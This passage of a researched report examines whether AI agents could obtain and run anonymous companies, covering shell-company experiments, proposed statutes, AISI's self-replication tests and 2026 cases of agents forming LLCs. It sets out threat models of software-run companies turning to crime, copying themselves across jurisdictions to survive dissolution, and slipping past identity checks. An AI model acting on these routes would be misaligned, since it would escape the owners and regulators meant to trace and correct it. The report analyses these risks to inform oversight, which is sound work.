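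An in-person check would make it hard for software to invent an owner. But EU law requires member states to offer online formation for at least some companies, so the EU would have to change its rules first. The check also wouldn't stop a real person from renting out their name. Knobel accepts that an AI agent could hire such a person, and relies on personal liability to make people refuse. But the risk of a criminal penalty did not deter SP Trading's director, and a figurehead with no savings can't compensate anyone.

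### Statutes for companies run by software

Several states have company laws that provide for the use of software, but mostly to carry out people's decisions. A 2018 Vermont statute allows an LLC to "provide for its governance, in whole or in part, through blockchain technology", a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralized autonomous organizations, whose members typically hold digital tokens and vote through software. These organizations have human participants, but they may be difficult to find because blockchain systems often let people stay anonymous. By contrast, Delaware requires the directors of ordinary corporations to be human.

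The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, would go further by creating a new kind of company, the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), with an AI agent as its manager. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house to pass. Quinn reports that nobody had introduced it as of 19 November.

PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* describes the main safeguards. Each AIC would have a single member, a human or an organization, who would have to give it enough capital. The member would lose limited liability for underfunding the AIC or using it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. AICs could operate only in a "sandbox", a trial supervised by a committee that includes the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice of the state's supreme court. Spotlight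 Delaware adds that the state would temporarily relax some regulations for participating companies.

Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, argue in *Fortune* (2026) that the AIC would make an agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable". Both have an interest in the plan. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that Patibanda-Sanchez would help to run the scheme and that Nay's firm is building it.

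The AIC has an owner, so it would be easier to trace than Bayern's company. But the owner can be an organization, which might be an LLC with no named owner. The chain of ownership could then end at another shell unless the committee insists on learning which human is behind the organization. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because the draft exempts many AIC records submitted to the state from Delaware's freedom of information law.

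### Laws that deny AI personhood

By contrast, Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The laws stop government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person, as SAN reports in *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was pending in June 2026.

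These laws would do little to stop Bayern's scheme, in which the state recognises only the company. Two bills come closer, because they also cover company posts:

- Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager and make any such appointment void, according to an analysis by the Ohio Legislature. An AI system could not own property either. Its assets would count as belonging to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.
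- Missouri's House Bill 1746 would likewise exclude AI from personhood and from company posts, according to a summary from the Missouri House of Representatives.

Both bills were still pending in June 2026, as were others in Tennessee, South Carolina and Washington.

Ohio's property rule is the more useful one for tracing a company, because the chain of ownership then ends with a human or an ordinary company. It could also lead to disputes over which human or company that is, since the AI system's developer, deployer and operator may all be different. *Ohio House Bill 469*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, quotes the bill's definition of AI as covering systems that use "rules-based logic", so even simple software might qualify. A founder could still form the company in another state and argue that Ohio has no say in its internal affairs.

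Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after 21 April. The bill's sponsor told reporters he would look for ways to revive some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). A Kentucky legislator plans a bill to deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

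### The A-corp: a registered company for AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a company form for AI agents that the authorities can trace, called the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". Humans would own it, AI systems would run it, and it would have a company's usual legal powers. Unlike a Delaware LLC, it would have to disclose its owners when it was formed, and a sale would take effect only once the new owner was on record.

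A national registry would list each A-corp with a public key, a code that lets anyone check its digital signatures. The owner would give the matching private key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other AI systems. One might be allowed to read the company's email but not send money, while another could spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the signature against the registry in a fraction of a second. If an AI system caused harm, investigators could follow its permissions back to the A-corp and then to its owner, even if the system no longer existed.

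Arbel and colleagues do not expect everyone to register voluntarily, because criminals and their customers prefer to stay anonymous. They want the law to require AI agents that take significant economic actions to register, and to require businesses to check the agents' credentials. This know-your-customer rule for software should be easier to enforce than the rule for providers, because a computer can reject a bad signature without human judgement.

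But a valid signature proves only that someone with the right key approved the action, not that the registered owner is the real one. The proposal depends on checking a human's identity when the A-corp is formed, a step many providers skipped in the experiments. It is also unclear how public the owner's name would be. The paper describes A-corps as publicly tying AI actions to known humans, but elsewhere compares them to credit cards, where a shop sees a valid card and only the bank knows whose it is.

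Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises an economic problem that Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank raises with AI personhood in general. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them. If an owner has $1 million at stake in one A-corp, a victim with a $1 million claim could recover all of it. If the owner splits the business into 100 A-corps with $10,000 each, the same victim can normally reach only $10,000, even if every A-corp meets a minimum capital requirement. Zucca adds that many entities may run on the same AI model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once.

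Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability but would let courts hold owners personally responsible in some cases, as they already can with ordinary companies. This may be hard to do. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which they cite, a taxi owner had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and minimal insurance, and New York's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable. If courts prove too lenient with A-corps, Arbel and colleagues would consider removing limited liability.

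They also disagree with Knobel about deterrence. They argue that an AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the threat of losing an A-corp's assets should influence its behaviour even though nobody can imprison it. That threat may deter an agent that manages a valuable business over many years, but it is less likely to deter one that needs the company only for a single task.

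*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) rejects legal personhood for AI more broadly and recommends that natural persons stay in control. Human ownership of an A-corp might not meet that recommendation, because A-corps are meant to let AI systems act without continuous human oversight. Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps could accumulate a large share of the economy, but argue that AI will do so in some form anyway, and that governments can tax and regulate companies they can see.

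### A human-controlled holding company

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a structure that needs no new statute. An AI system runs an operating company, which makes contracts and holds assets. A holding company owns the operating company and serves as its director, with the power to veto decisions or shut it down. A human with legal duties to act responsibly controls the holding company. A pilot is under development in Cyprus, chosen partly because its law allows one company to be the director of another.

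The operating company would publish quarterly reports, keep secure logs of important decisions and undergo a yearly outside audit. Breaking the criminal law would automatically suspend the AI system's authority. Half the profits would stay in the company, and the other half would pay for research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance, including the possible recognition of artificial entities. The pilot would therefore fund advocacy for its own cause, which is a reason for caution in using it as evidence.

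For tracing ownership, the beneficial owner in Brensing's structure is clearly the human who controls the holding company, and that person has real power over the business. But having one company direct another is also a familiar way to hide an owner, and Knobel lists corporate directors among the devices that secretive owners use. Reporting and audits would distinguish Brensing's structure, but a founder who wanted secrecy could copy the structure without them.

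Brensing also considers the objection that the structure merely moves responsibility from people to a company with limited assets. Brensing replies that victims would at least have an obvious company to sue, and that courts can reach the people behind it if they set it up to evade the law. But if the AI system causes an expensive accident and the owner has done nothing wrong, a victim who knows exactly who owns the company may still be unable to collect more than the two companies hold.

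## How much do the experiments say about AI systems acquiring companies?

The experiments are direct evidence of how providers would respond to a person who wants an anonymous company to hand over to software, because to providers that person would look just like one of the invented consultants. They are weaker evidence about an AI system that tries to get a company by itself. AI agents formed companies in 2026, but in the best-documented cases people gave the instructions, set spending limits or had to put a name on the paperwork.

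### Why LoPucki expects such companies to turn to crime

Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), a law review article responding to Bayern, is the main attempt to connect the experiments with AI. It concerns companies in which software makes every decision and humans can no longer modify the software. The shop in San Francisco would not qualify if its owners can overrule Luna.

Bayern saw little danger in ownerless companies, since software can already do almost anything a company can if one human cooperates. LoPucki replies that removing the human makes the company more dangerous. Even an unscrupulous owner usually has some limit, as well as relatives, colleagues and a fear of prison, while software may have none of these. Immunity to prison helps a criminal business much more than an honest one, so LoPucki expects companies without humans to have their greatest advantage in crime.

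A company would be useful to the software because some things are hard to do without one. A program could encrypt people's files and collect a ransom in cryptocurrency, but it could not lease a building, open a bank account or sue somebody who cheated it. It could pretend to be a human, but that would be fraud, and someone could expose it at any time. A company is lawful, and customers are used to dealing with companies whose staff change.

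LoPucki also expects the software to protect itself by making copies. If copies run companies in three countries, a court can dissolve one company without affecting the other two. A human who wanted the same protection would have to recruit and trust other people, or run all the companies personally and risk a court treating them as one. In LoPucki's example, ten jurisdictions are each 90% likely to ban such companies, and a system with a company in each can expect one to survive. That is the correct average, but if the ten decisions were independent, there would be a 35% chance that all ten jurisdictions would ban them. Governments also imitate and pressure each other, which makes ten bans more likely.

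Copying a company is cheap, though not quite as cheap as LoPucki implies. He writes that it can take as little as an hour and cost as little as $70, but Delaware's one-hour service cost $1,000. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports a similar warning from two researchers, so the concern is still current.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that a state can dissolve any company it has created, so an AI-run company already has an off-switch. But the state has to know which company to dissolve, and dissolving it does not stop the software, which may already control another company elsewhere.

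### Would competition between governments protect them?

LoPucki doubts that governments could prevent this, because they compete to register companies. A company can register in one place, do business almost anywhere else, and remain under the company law of the place that registered it. A government that bans control by software may therefore just lose companies and their fees to another government. Small states could lose a large share of their revenue, since company fees and taxes supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's in the mid-2000s.

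An existing company can also move to another jurisdiction. LoPucki examined eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that six let companies both enter and leave by at least one legal route, such as a merger. China and Japan did not. The sample is small, and for one of the six, a free-trade zone in the United Arab Emirates, LoPucki inferred that moves were allowed because nothing prohibited them.

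LoPucki also tested Delaware's rules by forming a corporation there. The state requires a corporation's directors to be human, but its statute lets the founding document omit the board. LoPucki's corporation had no board and named an LLC as its manager. Delaware accepted the papers and later an annual report that named no director, and in August 2017 it still listed the corporation as in good standing. This is good evidence that the registry did not check for a human manager, but it doesn't show that a court would uphold the arrangement in a dispute, and LoPucki, a law professor, was behind the corporation throughout.

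The shell-company experiments are partial evidence against the theory that competition leads to laxity. Providers in tax havens were the most careful, though they should have been the least careful if competition always led to laxity, since those places depend on company fees. They were probably careful because larger countries had threatened to blacklist their governments. Outside pressure can therefore overcome competition, at least on identity checks. But nobody put the same pressure on the United States, which LoPucki calls the world's largest supplier of anonymous companies, and a founder needs only one willing jurisdiction.

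LoPucki was pessimistic about American reform, and his article cites an estimate that a federal bill on company ownership had a 1% chance of passing. Congress did pass such a law, but the Treasury has since exempted nearly every company it covered, so his pessimism has held up better than the estimate.

Delaware's plan for AI-managed companies also fits the theory only in part. The state that leads the American market is proposing a new product, as LoPucki would predict. But the product comes with rules, including a duty to keep a log of the company's activities, according to the Fortune article by two of the plan's backers. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that on 26 October James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan. The harder problem is that a founder could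 still avoid the log by forming an ordinary LLC.

### How LoPucki uses the experiments

Anonymity matters to LoPucki because it hides that a company has no human behind it. Where companies don't have to name an owner, a missing name arouses no suspicion. If every company had to name its beneficial owner, one controlled by software would have to disclose that or lie. If it lied, investigators could question the supposed owner, and the World Bank's study of corruption cases found that amateur front men usually confess when the police arrive.

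LoPucki describes both Sharman's first test and the global experiment, and concludes that neither criminals nor AI-run companies would have much trouble finding a willing provider. The conclusion about criminals follows fairly closely from the results, but humans ran both tests, so extending it to AI is an extrapolation.

The article also makes the global experiment sound closer to a purchase than it was. It calls the emails "requests for anonymous incorporation", but nearly all of them asked which identity documents the customer should supply. It cites the results as evidence of how easily people can form companies without proving who they are, though the researchers in that experiment only collected offers and did not form any companies.

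But LoPucki's argument does not depend on the experiments. The article calls providers "merely a convenience", since founders can deal directly with a government registry, and most American states did not ask who owned a new company. So strict providers would not be enough to identify owners in the United States. A government could learn more about its exposure from the experiments if its registry checked who owned new companies, or if its law required founders to use a licensed provider.

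### From an offer to a working company

An AI system would need more than a favorable reply from a provider to use a company. The table separates the stages of acquiring and using one and shows how far researchers tested each.

| Stage | What researchers tested | What remains unknown about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Thousands of emails to providers from 2007 to 2021 | Whether providers would serve a customer they knew was software |
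| Identity check | Which documents providers said they required | Whether providers would detect an invented person or a false document |
| Payment | Five purchases by Sharman and the Planet Money journalists | Whether software could pay without using a human's account |
| Bank account | More than 15,000 emails to banks, and a few accounts that Sharman opened | Whether a bank would notice that no human controlled the customer |
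| Continued operation | A few transfers | Whether the company could keep its bank, pay its taxes and answer a lawsuit |

The experiments provide plenty of evidence about whether providers will offer an anonymous company, but little about what happens after the offer. Sharman's first test went further than the global experiment, but with far fewer firms. According to LoPucki, only two of the 17 providers that offered an anonymous company in that test would also arrange a bank account with no identification at all. Sharman noted that later changes in the law might have closed even those two routes.

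Almost none of the experiments tested whether a company could keep operating after it was formed. Sharman made a few transfers, and LoPucki's Delaware corporation did no business that might have prompted questions from a bank or customer.

These stages differ in how much they slow down a patient buyer. If nine out of ten firms refuse, the buyer can try more firms, but trying another firm in the same country does not help if every company there must have a director who passes the same government check.

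### Reasons to apply the results to software

The providers in the experiments never met their customers, and in the global experiment the customers were fictitious. A provider that asked for no information or documents could not tell whether a person or a program had written the email it received. Current AI systems can easily write such emails and answer follow-up questions.

The results are therefore more relevant to AI than they would be if researchers had visited providers' offices. A provider that skips the identity check may miss its only chance to discover that there is no human customer.

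A low success rate is also less of an obstacle to software than to a person. In 2011 and 2012, a shopper needed an average of 11 or 12 approaches to get an offer without identification. If better enforcement cut such offers by 90%, from 8.4% of approaches to 0.84%, the average would rise to about 119. At five minutes an email, that would take a person about ten hours of tedious work, and some people would give up, while an AI agent could do it for a small computing bill.

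The most lenient provider that an agent can find therefore matters more than the average one. A government could greatly improve its providers' average conduct and still leave at least one willing to form an anonymous company for an agent. The researchers' country rankings would not show this because they are based on averages.

Repeated approaches carry some risk, though, because providers may notice a pattern. If thousands of agents began sending similar requests, providers would probably ignore more strangers. This is one reason agents might get fewer replies than the researchers did.

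### Reasons for caution

Humans were behind every email and purchase, although the customers were invented. Sharman had a credit card, a postal address and a driver's license, and could have produced a passport. An AI system with none of these could get the same first reply but fail at the next step.

The results also predate Britain's identity checks and the changes to American ownership reporting, so their average can't show the net effect of the two. Banks remain a further obstacle, and they were probably stricter than providers.

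The experiments did not test whether providers could recognise a false document, so they could also make the checks look stronger than they are. Knobel, writing for the Tax Justice Network, treats a wholly invented nominee as a problem for registries and for the businesses that must check their customers. Knobel also doubts that tests designed to tell humans from software will keep working.

A more basic objection is that an AI system may not need to deceive anyone, because a willing human can form the company, show a genuine passport and then leave the decisions to software. LoPucki lists several possible motives, including curiosity, profit, terrorism and avoiding blame for what the software does later. If figureheads like SP Trading's director are easy to hire, refusing customers without passports would not keep software from controlling companies, though it would give the police someone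 to question.

An AI system may not need a company of its own either. An agent that works for a business can already use that business's accounts, contracts and reputation. LoPucki's ransomware example begins with a crime that requires no company. Lacking a company would matter little for a single cryptocurrency theft, but much more for a plan to own property, employ people and build up wealth over many years.

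The experiments apply most directly to the founder in Bayern's scheme, who is human and would go through the same steps as any other customer. For an AI system acting alone, they show that a common obstacle was often missing at the start, but not that the system could get past the remaining ones.

### Tests of AI agents

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has measured some abilities that the experiments could not. Its RepliBench tests cover the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. Some of them are simplified versions of real tasks, such as passing a financial service's know-your-customer checks and buying computing power from a cloud company.

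AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These figures cover all 11 tests together, so they don't show how often models passed customer checks.

AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. This is only an illustration, since a model that is good at one step is probably good at others and could retry after a failure.

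The models of 2025 did best at the early steps, getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new computers and staying there. LoPucki's argument assumes nearly the reverse, that copying the software is easy and the company is the important addition. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the results show the trend better than they show what AI can do now.

If an agent runs on a private model, the companies that supply the AI and the computing power can also act as a check on it, even when no provider or registry has done so. The agent can't simply take a copy of the model with it, and the model's owner can close the agent's account. But a model with publicly available weights, the numbers that make it work, can run on any suitable computer, and AISI found that people can cheaply remove such a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

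### Agents that formed companies in 2026

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, which builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed an Ohio company called Aineko LLC. According to JBizNews, ClawBank said that nobody had directly instructed Manfred to do so and that the agent had also obtained an employer identification number, which American businesses use for tax. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, who believes this was the first time an AI agent had "autonomously initiated and completed" the formation of its own corporation.

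Humans had a part in it even without a direct instruction, because ClawBank built the agent and gave it tools for this kind of task. ClawBank also had a commercial reason to stress Manfred's independence, since it announced at the same time that other agents could use its service to form companies.

The tax number is a stronger sign of a human's involvement. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* requires an applicant to name a "responsible party", who must be a person with control over the business and its money, and to give that person's own taxpayer number. A nominee does not qualify. So either a human controlled Aineko LLC or Manfred's application was wrong. Either way, the case does not show that an agent can lawfully complete the whole process without a human's name.

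Reports about Manfred's bank account are harder to reconcile. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post on the blog of the cryptocurrency company BlockEden.xyz, describes an account in the LLC's name, for which the agent supplied the customer information that banking law requires. JBizNews reports that Manfred claimed to have a bank account before it registered the Ohio company. If there was an earlier account, it must have belonged to somebody else.

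Four weeks later, the financial company Meow began offering a similar service to the public. Arvanaghi (2026) explains in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that a customer's AI agent can form a company in any American state and open a business account for it in one conversation. By default, the agent can't move money on its own, and the customer sets the limits on payments. Crawford (2026) describes Meow's own demonstration in *Form Your LLC in Claude*. Crawford got a Delaware LLC, an account and a payment card this way, giving the prompts and answering the agent's questions.

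| Case | What the agent did | What humans did |
|---|---|---|
| Aineko LLC, Ohio | Formed the company and obtained a tax number, according to ClawBank | Built the agent and its tools; tax rules required a named person in control |
| Crawford's LLC, Delaware | Handled the formation and the account application | Asked for the company and answered questions |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Chooses stock, sets prices and hires staff, as Quinn reports | Own the business |

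These agents did much of a provider's work, which makes providers a less reliable point for checking identity. A person can now ask an agent to form a company without contacting a formation firm, and somebody has to make sure that the new service checks identity as the firm should have.

Meow's service also makes it easier for human owners to form many companies. Arvanaghi suggests a separate company for each agent or project, partly so that the "blast radius stays small" if something goes wrong. This is ordinary business planning, but it could also leave a victim with a claim against a nearly empty company, a risk Zucca warns of for AI entities in general. LoPucki expected rapid copying from software with no owner, but the same problem can arise while humans are fully in charge.

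None of these cases involves a company with no human behind it. But they are public because firms wanted publicity, so they would leave out companies whose founders wanted secrecy. Knobel suggests in ACAMS Today that companies without humans may already exist unnoticed, because few countries have public ownership registers. That is possible. The lack of registers would explain why nobody had found such companies, but it isn't evidence that any exist.

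### Where to check for a human

LoPucki thinks controlling such companies would require four changes: regulation of how advanced AI is programmed, a ban on software controlling companies, disclosure of every company's beneficial owner, and automatic international tracing of money. The experiments are mainly relevant to disclosure.

The experiments also help in judging one of Knobel's proposals. He suggests that a licensed professional could confirm that a real human is behind each new company, since "regulated professionals have something to lose". The contrast between strict haven providers and lax British ones suggests that his proposal would depend on inspections and a real risk of losing the licence.

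Inspectors would also need to look for more than a passport copy on file, because an uncertified scan is poor evidence that the person in it sent the email. A check at the registry would apply whichever provider or agent files the papers. The tax authority could also do the check, since the IRS still asks for a responsible human even though most American companies no longer report their owners to FinCEN. But the IRS asks only for a name and a number, and Aineko LLC shows how little an outsider can learn from a company having met that requirement.

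The method of the original experiments could answer some of the remaining questions. Researchers could randomly assign each provider a request from a human client, an AI agent acting for a named human, or an AI agent that names nobody, keeping the requests otherwise identical. Comparing the replies would show whether providers treat these clients differently. To learn whether an agent could get a working company, the researchers would also have to follow the request through the registry and the bank, with legal permission and a human ready to stop it.
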